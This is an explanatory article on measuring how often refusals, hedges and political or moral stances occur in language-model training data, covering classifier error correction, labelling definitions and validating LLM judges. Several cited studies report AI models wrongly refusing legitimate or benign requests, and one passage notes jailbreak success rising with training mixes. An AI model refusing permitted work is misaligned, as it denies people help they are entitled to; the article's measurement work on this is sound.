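# Estimating How Often Refusals, Hedges and Stances Occur in Large Datasets with Imperfect Classifiers

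## Why counting a classifier's hits gives the wrong rate

Prevalence estimation means working out what share of a large collection belongs to some category without examining every item. Epidemiologists use it for diseases, and people who build or audit training data for language models use it for kinds of response. A chatbot learns how to respond partly from datasets of prompts paired with example responses, which can contain millions of pairs. Some of the responses refuse the request, some hedge (qualify or withhold an answer because of uncertainty), and others take a stance on a disputed question.

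A million responses are too many for people to read, so a program labels them. Dividing the number of labelled refusals by the total usually gives the wrong rate. For an uncommon category, the result can be several times too high even when the program labels 97% of the responses correctly.

### Why anyone wants the share

A reviewer who reads responses one at a time will find most refusals and most admissions of uncertainty defensible. But the reviewer can't tell from a single response what proportion of the dataset is like it, and that proportion affects the model.

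In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) a small Brazilian Portuguese model six separate times, once on each of six data mixes. Every mix contained the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, and only the amount of general-purpose data varied. When general data was 10% of the mix, refusals made up about 76%, and the model wrongly refused 11 of 34 legitimate test requests (32.4%). When general data was 50%, refusals made up about 42%, and the model wrongly refused 2 of the 34 (5.9%). The test was small and each mix had only one training run, so the rise to 11.8% when general data reached 60% could easily be noise. The fall from 11 wrongful refusals to 2 is harder to put down to chance.

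Larger models show the same trend. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), adding one benign prompt for every harmful one cut an 8-billion-parameter model's refusals of plain benign prompts from 32–36% to 14–17%. But attempts to trick the model into harmful answers succeeded more often, rising from 2.1% to 5.1% under one training scheme and from 3.1% to 7.9% under another. *DataRx* (2026) describes a similar trade-off as the proportion of safety data varies, except on a safety dataset named BeaverTails, where a larger proportion made models less safe, perhaps because the examples were poor. The proportion of safety data isn't the only thing that matters, but it's one of the few properties of a dataset that an auditor can measure.

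The evidence on hedges is thinner. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a large loss of accuracy to a fine-tuning stage dominated by "I don't know" answers. It proposes holding such answers to 20–30%, but leaves this to future work. For stances, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports an average of about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one across the datasets examined. Close reading does not reliably reveal what a dataset will do to a model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine-learning researchers who read ordinary-looking training data were right in 63% of trials when predicting a behaviour it induced, where guessing would score 50%.

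### Four kinds of label

A classifier is any procedure that sorts items into or out of a category. It can be as crude as string matching. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) matched a list of stock refusal phrases against a sample of 256 examples from a safety-tuning dataset to find responses that open with a refusal. A classifier can also be an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to label or grade texts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) distinguishes judges that compare several outputs and pick the best from judges that grade each response separately against a rubric, which is the kind needed to count refusals.

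Whatever the classifier, each response ends up in one of four cells. Take an invented dataset of 1,000,000 responses, of which 34,483 really are refusals, and an invented classifier that flags 60,000:

| | Flagged as a refusal | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 31,034 | 3,449 | 34,483 |
| Not a refusal | 28,966 | 936,551 | 965,517 |
| Total | 60,000 | 940,000 | 1,000,000 |

The auditor sees only the bottom row, and can afford to have people label 1,000 of the responses by hand.

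The prevalence, written θ, is the true share of refusals, here 3.45%. The flagged share, p, is 6.0%. Four more quantities describe how good the classifier is:

- Sensitivity (Se), also called recall, is the share of true refusals that the classifier flags: 31,034 of 34,483, or 0.90.
- Specificity (Sp) is the share of non-refusals that it leaves alone: 936,551 of 965,517, or 0.97. One minus specificity is the false-positive rate, 0.03.
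- Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are refusals: 31,034 of 60,000, or 0.52. Nearly half the flags are false.
- Youden's J is Se + Sp − 1, here 0.87. It is the gap between the rate at which the classifier flags refusals (0.90) and the rate at which it flags everything else (0.03). A perfect classifier has a J of 1 and a useless one has a J of 0.

Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, named the practice of reporting p as if it were θ "classify and count". In the example, the classifier labels 96.8% of all responses correctly, but classify and count gives a rate of 6.0% when the true rate is 3.45%, an overstatement of 74%.

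The two kinds of mistake come from groups of very different size. The classifier misses a tenth of the refusals, which are rare, and wrongly flags 3% of the other items, which make up nearly the whole dataset. Biswas and Mukherjee (2020) show in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* that the error in the estimated share is the difference between the numbers of false negatives and false positives, divided by the number of items. Here that is 25,517 in a million, or 2.55 percentage points. They also prove that this error can never exceed the classifier's overall error rate. That limit offers some reassurance when half the items are refusals, but almost none here, where the error rate is 3.2% and the prevalence is 3.45%.

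### How the flagged share depends on the true one

A response can pick up a flag in two ways. It may be a refusal (probability θ) that the classifier catches (probability Se). Or it may be something else (probability 1 − θ) that the classifier flags by mistake (probability 1 − Sp). Adding the two gives

p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

With the example's numbers, 0.0345 × 0.90 + 0.9655 × 0.03 = 0.031 + 0.029 = 0.060.

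Subtracting θ from both sides and collecting terms gives the bias of classify and count:

p − θ = (1 − Sp) − θ(2 − Se − Sp)

The first term is the false-positive rate, which is the whole of the error when the dataset contains no refusals. The second term grows with θ and pulls the other way. They cancel at one prevalence only,

θ* = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp)

Below this crossing point the count is too high, and above it the count is too low. The example's classifier has its crossing point at 0.03 / 0.13, or 23.1%. The same classifier, with the same error rates, would give these results on datasets with other true rates:

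| True share | Flagged share | Error in percentage points | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | +3.0 | 0% |
| 1% | 3.9% | +2.9 | 23% |
| 3.45% | 6.0% | +2.55 | 52% |
| 10% | 11.7% | +1.7 | 77% |
| 23.1% | 23.1% | 0 | 90% |
| 50% | 46.5% | −3.5 | 97% |

Precision ranges from 0 to 97% down the table, even though the classifier stays the same. Precision measured on one dataset therefore doesn't apply to another where refusals are rarer or more common.

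The crossing point depends heavily on the classifier. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the example of an LLM judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which has a crossing point of 75%. Such a judge overstates any rate below 75%, which includes the rates of nearly every category an auditor of refusals is likely to care about.

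Forman saw the same pattern in real text classifiers. One, trained on 100 positive and 100 negative examples, scored nearly 90% on F-measure, a standard summary of precision and recall. Forman then varied the share of positives in the test set, and the classifier's counts were wrong whenever that share differed from the even split used in training. Forman calls it ill-conceived to fix this by adjusting the classifier's threshold until false positives and false negatives balance, because the balance depends on the prevalence, which is unknown.

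Comparisons between datasets suffer too, even when the error rates stay put. Suppose a second dataset has twice the example's share of refusals, 6.9%. The classifier flags 9.0% of it, so a doubling looks like a rise of half. In percentage points, any true difference shrinks by the factor J. (If the error rates themselves differ between the datasets, the comparison can go wrong in either direction.)

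When a category is very rare, false positives cause almost all of the error in its measured rate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest that estimates daily what fraction of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. Missed cases affect the count much less, since a sensitivity of 0.90 lowers it by at most a tenth. Pinterest publishes the uncorrected figure when the false-positive rate is relatively small, and its rule of thumb is to start correcting once that rate reaches about a tenth of the measured level. In the refusal example, the false-positive rate is half the measured level, well above that threshold.

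When Menezes and colleagues tested their finished model, a heuristic for spotting refusals found no refusal in 6 of 218 responses to harmful requests, which put harmful compliance at 2.8%. They read the six and found one real failure, which lowered the rate to 0.46%. They don't describe checking the other 212, so their audit could only lower the count.

### Why a bigger dataset does not help

Labeling more responses gives a more precise estimate of p, the share the classifier flags, but doesn't correct for the classifier's mistakes. Running the example's classifier on 10,000 randomly chosen responses would estimate p to within about half a percentage point. Running it on all million removes the sampling error, and the result is still 6.0%. The false positives don't average out, because they occur at the same 3% rate in each additional batch.

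More data can mislead a careless reader further, because it narrows the interval around the wrong rate. The interval from the 10,000 responses, roughly 5.5% to 6.5%, excludes the true value. Lee and colleagues point out that as the machine-labelled set grows, its contribution to the variance of the corrected estimate goes to zero. The remaining variance comes from uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity, which only more human labels can reduce.

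Another option is to skip the classifier and label a random sample by hand, which may well be sensible for a single count of a fairly common category. Forman roughly estimated that it takes about 100 labelled items to establish a rate of 40% to within 10 points, but 1,500 to establish a rate of 4% to within one point. In the refusal example, 1,000 hand labels used this way would give a margin of about 1.1 points around 3.45%, which is smaller than the 2.55-point error from counting the classifier's million labels.

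### Where the problem comes from

Medical screening has the same problem. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment, which rearranges the equation for p to solve for θ. They also argued that a procedure should be called a test only if it detects disease better than chance, meaning that J is above 0. When J is 0, the flagged share equals the false-positive rate whatever the prevalence, so no adjustment can recover the prevalence from it.

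Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give a medical example with numbers similar to the refusal example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Adjusting for the test's sensitivity of 0.941 and specificity of 0.969 lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the specificity was estimated from only 32 people, and the standard error of the adjusted prevalence is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

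Machine learning researchers took up the problem separately. Biswas and Mukherjee credit Forman's 2005 paper with introducing it to the field as "quantification", the estimation of class shares as a goal distinct from labelling single items. Forman continued the work until 2008. *Semi-automated estimation of weighted rates for e-commerce catalog quality monitoring* notes that others had derived the adjustment before him. Such repeated work seems to have been typical of the subject. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2021) describes a research community spread over statistics, data mining and several applied fields, whose members often compared their methods only with those of their own field. Even in a 2016 tweet-sentiment competition that had a quantification task, almost all the entrants in that task simply classified and counted.

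The old equation is in use again because of LLM judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) restates it with the judge in place of the screening test. Lee and colleagues (2026) say that evaluations using a judge still commonly report the uncorrected fraction.

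## Defining what counts as a refusal, a hedge or a stance

The count of 34,483 refusals in the invented dataset depends on how a refusal is defined. A different definition would change the true rate, as well as the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, which an auditor measures against labels based on that definition. The auditor should therefore write down four decisions before anyone labels a response: which items make up the population, what unit to count, how to handle duplicates, and how to label borderline cases.

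### Population, unit and duplicates

The population is the set of items that the rate describes. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran 7,664 prompts through several models, including Anthropic's Opus 5. The provider's filter blocked 794 prompts before they reached Opus 5, and the model wrote refusals to another 790. Opus 5's refusal rate is therefore 10.3% of all prompts, 11.5% of the prompts that reached it, or 20.7% of all prompts if blocked prompts count as refusals. A training dataset made from such logs may record blocked prompts as empty responses or error messages, and the auditor has to decide whether those rows belong in the population.

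The unit counted can change the result even more. Suppose ten invented conversations each contain four replies from the assistant, and each reply has five sentences of 20 words. In three of the conversations, the assistant refuses once, in a single sentence. Then 30% of conversations contain a refusal, but only 7.5% of replies and 1.5% of sentences do. If each refusing phrase is five words long ("I can't help with that"), these phrases make up about 0.4% of the words. All four figures correctly describe the same conversations. The refusal example counts responses, meaning single replies.

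Refusals are often formulaic, so the definition needs a rule for counting duplicates. Suppose 20,000 of the example's 34,483 refusals are an identical stock sentence and nothing else repeats. Deleting the extra copies leaves 14,484 refusals among 980,001 responses, and the rate drops from 3.45% to 1.5%. A model is trained on every copy, so an auditor who wants to know what is in its training data should probably keep them. Near-duplicates also need a similarity cut-off. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models refuse, treated two prompts as duplicates when they shared more than 80% of the distinct words in the pair.

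### Reasons for refusing

Borderline cases take the most work to classify, and for refusals the first question is how broad the category should be. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) defines refusals very broadly. It collects them from public training datasets and sorts them by reason into 16 categories, divided between things a model should not do and things it cannot do.

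Six of the 16 categories cover "should not" reasons: a developer's instruction, the law, hazardous information, intellectual property, privacy, and explicit or offensive content. Eight cover "cannot" reasons. A model may lack the right medium (it can't draw) or the skill. The information may be newer than its training, unknown to anyone, absent from its training data, or something only the user can supply. The user may ask for a personal preference that the model doesn't have, or the question may rest on a false premise. The last two categories are "Not a Refusal" and an exception for tasks such as translating the user's own text.

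Under this scheme, refusals include replies that ask for the user's location before looking for a restaurant and replies that point out there was never a unicorn invasion. They don't include replies that fail at the task without declining it.

GPT-4o suggested categories for 8,650 items, and one of eight people checked each suggestion. Four people then labelled 501 of the items independently, without seeing the earlier labels. All four agreed on a single category in 27% of cases, and in 10.2% they used four or more categories between them. These figures make agreement look lower than it was, because people could assign several categories to one item. In over 70% of cases, at least three of the four shared a category. The team also chose the 501 items for variety, which favours unusual cases. The items had already passed a screen for refusals and the labels recorded why the model refused,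 so the 27% doesn't measure how often people agree on whether a reply is a refusal.

Models did no better at categorizing the reasons for refusals. A small classifier trained on synthetic refusals matched the annotators' majority category 52.47% of the time, and Mistral Large, the best of nine LLMs, matched it 52.10% of the time. Guessing would score about 6%. These models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better, but part of the shortfall comes from the labels, because when four annotators choose four different categories, there is no majority to match.

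None of this gives a refusal rate, because of how the team found the refusals. They started from a few known refusals, converted every item in the datasets into a vector (a list of numbers that places similar texts close together), and averaged the vectors of the known refusals. They had an LLM check the items nearest to that average, added the confirmed refusals to the set, and repeated the process a fixed number of times. This search is good at finding refusals that resemble the ones already found, but it misses an unknown number of unusual ones. The team found 4,894 refusals in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, but dividing that count by a million would mostly reflect how many rounds they ran and how many candidates they took per round.

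Von Recum and colleagues wrote that an unbiased examination would need many annotators to label a substantial random subset, and judged this infeasible. Their judgement seems fair for a breakdown of refusals by reason, because a random 8,650 responses from the invented dataset would contain only about 300 refusals, too few to spread over 14 reasons. But the same labels would be enough to estimate the overall refusal rate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

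### Borderline refusals

People agree more easily on whether a reply is a refusal than on the reason for the refusal. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which examines how models treat requests from cybersecurity defenders, annotators judging whether replies were refusals reached a κ (kappa) of 0.80. Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

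Between the flat refusals and the plain answers, though, published rules conflict. *ALTSTEER* (2026) gives an LLM judge three classes: full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares how models refuse harmful requests in English and Somali, and *Refusal Steering* (2025) deals with politically sensitive topics. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, sort replies into comply, refuse and ambiguous. Their rulings, with those of the two studies above, look like this:

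| Reply | Refusal | Compliance or another class |
|---|---|---|
| A warning, then a full answer | | *SomaliBench Eval*, *Refusal Steering*, Lee and Kondor |
| "I can't help", then a usable answer | | *SomaliBench Eval*, Li and colleagues; partial refusal in *ALTSTEER* |
| Only a safer alternative | *ALTSTEER*, *SomaliBench Eval*, Li and colleagues | |
| A deflection that never openly declines | Lee and Kondor, Li and colleagues | von Recum and colleagues |
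| A clarifying question | von Recum and colleagues | ambiguous for Lee and Kondor |
| Rejection of a question that has no meaningful answer | von Recum and colleagues | *ALTSTEER* |
| An admission of not knowing | von Recum and colleagues | often acceptable in *Refusal Steering* |

Suppose the refusal example contains 20,000 clarifying questions in addition to its 34,483 refusals. Counting the questions as refusals raises the rate from 3.4% to 5.4%. Treating them as ambiguous and dropping them from the total gives 3.5%.

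*Refusal Steering* defines refusal broadly. It includes replies that deny a well-documented event, or that offer blanket praise of a country's leaders when the user asked about a controversy, on the grounds that such replies avoid the question. Another auditor could just as well classify the same replies as pro-government stances.

Li and colleagues offer a way to keep such rulings consistent, using a taxonomy based on pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people do with words. An annotator first records whether a reply contains all of the requested output, a recognisable part of it or none, ignoring any statement in the reply about whether it complies. Only replies with none of the output are classified further, by the reason given (no reason, inability, policy or ethics), by whether the refusal is explicit or implied, and by other features such as an apology. The scheme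 also distinguishes offering an alternative from providing one in the same reply.

Two of the study's authors labelled 100 prompt-reply pairs independently. They agreed on every action and every reason (κ = 1.0 for both) and on nearly all the finer features (average κ = 0.953). The annotators had already gone through three rounds of practice and revised the codebook after each, so newcomers would probably agree less. GPT-5.5, prompted with the codebook and 25 worked examples, matched the final human labels on the action in 95% of cases (κ = 0.857). Its κ was only 0.605 on whether a reply had carried out an alternative, compared with 0.959 between the two people.

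The study covered 3,200 replies from 16 models to prompts chosen for being harmful. About 77% delivered nothing the user asked for and 4% delivered part of it, so counting partial compliance as refusal raises the refusal rate only to 81%. How an auditor counts alternatives matters more, because 39% of the refusals carried one out. Counting those replies as help would lower the refusal rate to about 47%.

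Matching stock phrases uses another definition of refusal, based on how a reply is worded rather than what it provides. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by phrase matching and 20.9% by LLM judges, since the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Phrase matching undercounted Opus 5's refusals, at 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because that model declines in more conversational language. Text after a refusal phrase doesn't prove that the model answered, since most refusals in the safety-tuning data that *Refuse without Refusal* sampled went on to give a rationale.

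Under the annotation rubric in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), annotators record the stance of the first clause, copy out the wording of the refusal, and note whether any content comes before it, instead of giving a single verdict. An auditor with records like these can apply a different rule later without relabelling everything.

The rules also need a class for replies that can't be scored and a plan for replies the judge refuses to score. The LLM judge in *SomaliBench Eval* refused to label 34 of 800 prompt-reply pairs. A native speaker labelled them by hand and found 14 refusals, 3 cases of compliance and 17 that were unclear. Dropping such items would remove some of the most sensitive material in the dataset.

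### Hedges: words or functions

The main choice in defining a hedge is between counting words and judging how they are used. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models judge 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum and scored each explanation with a word list. They subtracted the number of uncertainty markers ("perhaps", "seems") from the number of confidence markers ("clearly", "definitely") and divided by length to get a score per 100 words. This method is quick and repeatable, and it suits their purpose of comparing explanations, but it doesn't measure the share of replies that hedge. For example, a 100-word explanation with two uses of "clearly" and one "perhaps" contains a hedge but scores +1, which counts as confident.

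The bigger problem with word lists is that the same word can be a hedge in one sentence but not in another. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) defines hedges by function: they make a description less exact ("sort of"), weaken the speaker's commitment ("I think"), or assign a claim to someone else. "I think it's a little odd" is usually a hedge, but perhaps not when it answers the question "So what do you think?". In "he just hits the ground", the word "just" might soften the claim or mean "only".

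The rate of hedging depends on the unit counted. In transcripts of people retelling a Road Runner cartoon from memory, 1,424 of 5,508 lines (25.9%) contain a hedge, but hedges account for 1,728 of 39,746 words (4.3%).

On these transcripts, GPT-4o (given three examples) found 84.8% of the hedges, but only 61.3% of what it flagged were hedges, so it reported about 38% too many (84.8 / 61.3 ≈ 1.38). In a sample of 66 of its false alarms, 37 were disfluencies such as "uh", which the researchers chose not to count because a speaker may not intend them as signals. A looser definition could have included many of these, so part of the overcount comes from the definition rather than model error. BERT, a much smaller and older model that the researchers trained on their own labels, overcounted by only about 6%.

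High agreement between people didn't guarantee correct labels. Two coders reached a κ of 0.985 on a tenth of the transcripts, but when the team examined 100 mismatches between BERT and the human labels, they attributed 34 to the human coding. Some of these were oversights, and others were ambiguous in writing.

Hedges also take different forms in different kinds of text, so a codebook for spoken stories won't transfer directly to chatbot replies. Studies define "hedge" differently too. Li and colleagues count only phrases that soften a refusal ("I may not be able to"), and found none in 2,461 refusals. An auditor has to decide how to label "I don't know", which can be a hedge, a "cannot" refusal, or both. No labelling rule based on the text alone can determine whether a hedge expresses real uncertainty or only appears to.

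### Stances: target, direction and neutrality

A stance label needs a target (the claim, policy or person at issue) and a direction (for or against). The direction is undefined without a stated target. For example, someone who argues that a carbon tax would let the government scrap its other environmental rules is for the tax and against the rules.

Most of the difficulty is in the neutral class, which tends to include replies that never address the target, replies that set out both sides evenly, and replies that decline to give an opinion. Under the scheme of von Recum and colleagues, the last kind are refusals. The forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied usefully separates the verdict "no one is at fault" from "not enough information", which withholds a verdict.

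People have trouble keeping the two apart. When the models gave free-form advice, two annotators had to sort replies into five classes: the narrator at fault, the other party, everyone, no one, or no verdict. Their κ was 0.57, and the "no one" and "no verdict" classes were among those they confused. On the simpler question of whether the reply blamed the narrator, κ rose to 0.76. The LLM that did the sorting at scale put 40% of the validation replies in "no verdict", where the annotators put 15–19%. By its count 60% of those replies took a position, and by theirs 81–85% did. (The sample deliberately included extra ambiguous cases, so neither figure describes the whole set.)

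The measured rate of a stance also depends on whether the denominator includes neutral and off-topic responses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses discuss a carbon tax, with 30 in favour, 10 against and 60 neutral. Support is then 3% of all responses, 30% of those that discuss the tax, or 75% of those that take a side. The 75% figure makes the dataset look heavily slanted and the 3% figure makes the slant look trivial, so a report should give the counts behind whichever percentage it uses.

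### When annotators disagree

In equations for the flagged share, the prevalence θ is a fixed number. But if careful people disagree about individual responses, θ is defined only relative to a rule for combining their votes. Von Recum and colleagues set a threshold τ and count a response as a refusal if at least that share of annotators call it one.

Suppose four people label 1,000 responses. Twenty responses get four votes for "refusal", ten get three, ten get two, thirty get one, and the rest get none. The same votes give a refusal prevalence of 7% if one vote is enough, 4% if at least two are required, 3% if at least three are required, and 2% if the vote must be unanimous.

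Majority vote is the usual choice and gives a single number that is easy to explain. It needs an odd number of annotators or a rule for ties, and it doesn't show how close the votes were. A different threshold makes sense when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. For example, someone removing every possible refusal from a dataset might act on a single vote. The third option is to report the range, here 2% to 7%, next to the majority figure of 3%. This seems most honest when the votes are badly split, but it requires several labels per response. At four votes each, 1,000 hand labels cover only 250 responses.

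Annotators may disagree because they were careless, because the codebook has a gap, or because the text really can be read two ways. It helps to know which before choosing how to resolve the disagreement. More training fixes carelessness, and a new ruling fills a gap in the codebook. If the text is ambiguous, a ruling makes the labels consistent but doesn't make the other reading wrong.

Percentage agreement is a poor guide when the category is rare. If two people each flag 3 of 100 responses as refusals and have none in common, they agree on 94% of the items and both report a rate of 3%, yet they haven't agreed on a single refusal. Kappa is about −0.03 in this case, which reflects the problem, but it can also be low when people rarely disagree. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's quality checks, one reviewer answered yes for all 100 items and the other for 98, so they agreed on 98% of the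 items but κ was zero. For a rare category, the number of items that both people flagged is more informative than either statistic.

The labels used to test the classifier have to follow whatever rule the auditor picks. The classifier in the refusal example flags 6.0% of responses whether θ is defined by one vote or four, but its sensitivity and specificity differ between the two definitions. Error rates measured against unanimous labels therefore can't correct a count of majority-labeled refusals.

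## Choosing a classifier and measuring its errors

Once the auditor has a labelling rule, people can apply it to a set of responses, and the auditor can compare their labels with a classifier's to calculate the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Published tests of refusal detectors often report a single agreement figure instead. That figure doesn't show whether most errors are misses, which make a count too low, or false alarms, which make it too high.

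### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and LLM judges

A keyword list flags any response that contains one of a set of phrases. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a list of 31 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". Running such a list on a million responses takes very little compute, and anyone can see why it flagged a particular response. But it ignores context, so it would also flag "I'm sorry to hear about your father" and "I cannot recommend this film enough". Researchers still use the method, sometimes with a human check, as in *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

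Rules for matching words remove some of the errors. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva match whole words in their list of hedges, so "may" isn't counted inside "maybe", and they ignore a listed word if "not", "never" or another negation appears in the three words before it. The list still includes "could", which would match "you could fry the onions first", and has no entry that would match "I'm not sure".

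A trained classifier learns the category from labelled examples. Someone has to supply these (von Recum and colleagues used synthetic refusals), but the classifier usually takes little compute to run. Ready-made refusal classifiers also exist, but Goh, Khoo and colleagues, who test chatbots for Singapore's government technology agency, warn in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) that these were trained on generic data and may not recognise the way a particular application refuses.

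Stance classifiers need labelled examples for every topic. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) built five classifiers for each topic, such as gun control or atheism. Each classifier converts a text into a vector, compares it with the average vectors of texts that people had labelled "in favor" and "against", and gives a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). They then average the five scores, giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers. This works for measuring how a post on a known topic shifts when an AI edits it, which is their purpose. The scale has no separate value for off-topic texts, so an auditor counting stances in a general dataset would have to remove those first.

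An LLM judge needs only written instructions, which can include the auditor's whole codebook. Goh and colleagues found judges the most effective of the three methods in their pilot, because one judge could handle two chatbots that refused in different ways. The drawback is the cost per response. Quan and colleagues had about 20,000 responses to label, and GPT-4o, the most accurate detector they tested, required a paid call for each one. They therefore used a smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned on human refusal labels, and ran it on a single GPU.

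An auditor who needs only a rate, not a label for every response, can avoid most of this cost by running the judge on a random sample of 10,000 responses. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests another way to cut costs, which uses a cheap judge's label when its confidence is high and sends the remaining items to a stronger judge. An auditor using this method needs the error rates of the combined system, since neither judge's own rates describe it.

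### How well detectors agree with people

XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected a model's responses to these prompts. Three of the researchers independently labelled each response as a refusal or not, and all three agreed on 401 of the 450. On those 401, WildGuard, a language model built for moderation, matched the human label 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for string matching.

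The 96.3% figure excludes the 49 contested responses, which are the hardest to classify. When Joad and colleagues included them, using the majority label for all 450 responses, WildGuard's agreement fell to 89.5%. This implies that WildGuard matched the majority on only about a third of the contested responses. In one of these, a user asks how to get rid of bed bugs, and the model says it can't give specific pest control advice, then offers general information.

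Joad and colleagues regard these responses as ambiguous and don't count them as systematic classifier errors, which seems reasonable for any single response. But in the examples they show, WildGuard labelled the responses as refusals when people were divided, and errors in the same direction add up in a count.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports a similar tendency to overcount refusals. One author labelled 100 responses, chosen mostly from the kinds that judges were likely to get wrong. Two LLM judges agreed on 89 of them. Of those 89, the judges counted 66 as full or partial refusals and the author counted 60. Seven of the eight disagreements were responses that the judges called refusals and the author called compliance. Because the sample was deliberately hard, it is better evidence of the direction of the errors than of their frequency.

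Classifiers agree with humans more often when the judgment is easier. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), human labels for 200 random responses all matched those of the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, when the choice was between a refusal and a hallucination. Agreement dropped to 85.8% when the judge had to grade how plausible an answer was.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of invented code libraries, reports that its judge found every refusal among 138 hand-labelled responses. Its authors first labelled the responses without seeing the judge's output, then re-examined every disagreement with the judge. Such a check can correct human mistakes, but it tends to raise agreement because it misses cases where the person and the judge made the same mistake. Any re-examination should therefore include a sample of the agreements too.

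A judge can also be good at one label and poor at another. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), two reviewers checked 200 responses that a judge had sorted into helping, deflecting and flatly refusing. The judge's κ with the reviewers was 0.891 and 0.933, about as high as the reviewers' κ with each other (0.883). κ fell to 0.591 and 0.514 on whether a response showed "engagement", because the judge applied that label too often. Validating the refusal label therefore doesn't validate other labels from the same prompt.

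### Why the more accurate detector can give a worse count

Quan and colleagues provide the figures needed to predict how many refusals a detector will count. They took 200 responses from 32 models, had two people label each one, and settled disagreements by discussion, which gave 94 refusals and 106 compliant responses. The last column of the table below applies each detector's error rates to a hypothetical dataset in which 5% of responses are refusals.

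| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy on the test | Youden's J | Flagged share when 5% are refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.564 | 0.962 | 77.5% | 0.53 | 6.4% |
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.926 | 0.877 | 90.0% | 0.80 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.894 | 0.981 | 94.0% | 0.87 | 6.3% |

The fine-tuned judge is much more accurate than the keyword list on the test, but its estimate of the share of refusals is more than three times the true share. This is because it wrongly flags 12.3% of non-refusals, which make up 95% of the dataset.

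The keyword list's estimate of 6.4% is close to the true rate partly by luck. It consists of 2.8 points of real refusals and 3.6 points of false alarms, and the false alarms roughly offset the 2.2 points of refusals the list misses. More than half of the responses it flags aren't refusals, so it would be a poor tool for collecting examples. The errors also offset each other less as refusals become more common. If 30% of responses were refusals, the list would report about 20% and the fine-tuned judge about 36%, so the judge would be closer.

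Accuracy poorly predicts the error in a raw count for two reasons. First, it depends on the share of refusals in the test set, which was 47% here. If the share were 5%, the keyword list would be right on 94% of responses and the fine-tuned judge on 88%, so the keyword list would rank above the judge instead of below it. Second, misses and false alarms both lower accuracy, but they offset each other in a count.

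These specificities may not carry over to ordinary data. The test responses were replies to hazardous requests, which often produce warnings and partial help that look like refusals. A dataset full of recipes and code contains fewer such responses. If the fine-tuned judge wrongly flagged only 1% of non-refusals there, it would flag 5.6% of all responses, which is closer to the true refusal rate than the figure for either of the other classifiers in the table.

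The test was also small, with the keyword list's specificity estimated from only 4 false alarms among 106 responses and GPT-4o's from 2. An audit of a different keyword list in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) found only 4 false alarms in 4,500 outputs, although an LLM did most of the checking. Published error rates can help an auditor shortlist detectors, but the rates used to interpret a count should come from the dataset being counted.

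### Errors that lean one way

Many classifier errors come from features of the text that recur throughout a dataset, so they push the count in a consistent direction rather than cancelling out.

**Refusals.** Keyword lists tend to flag apologies and miss indirect refusals. In Quan and colleagues' test, the list missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones. *Refuse without Refusal* removed the stock refusal phrases from safety-training responses and kept only the explanations. A model trained on these answered a question about blowing up a house by calling the act illegal and dangerous, without an apology or a "cannot". A keyword list could find almost no refusals in a dataset written this way, even if every response declined.

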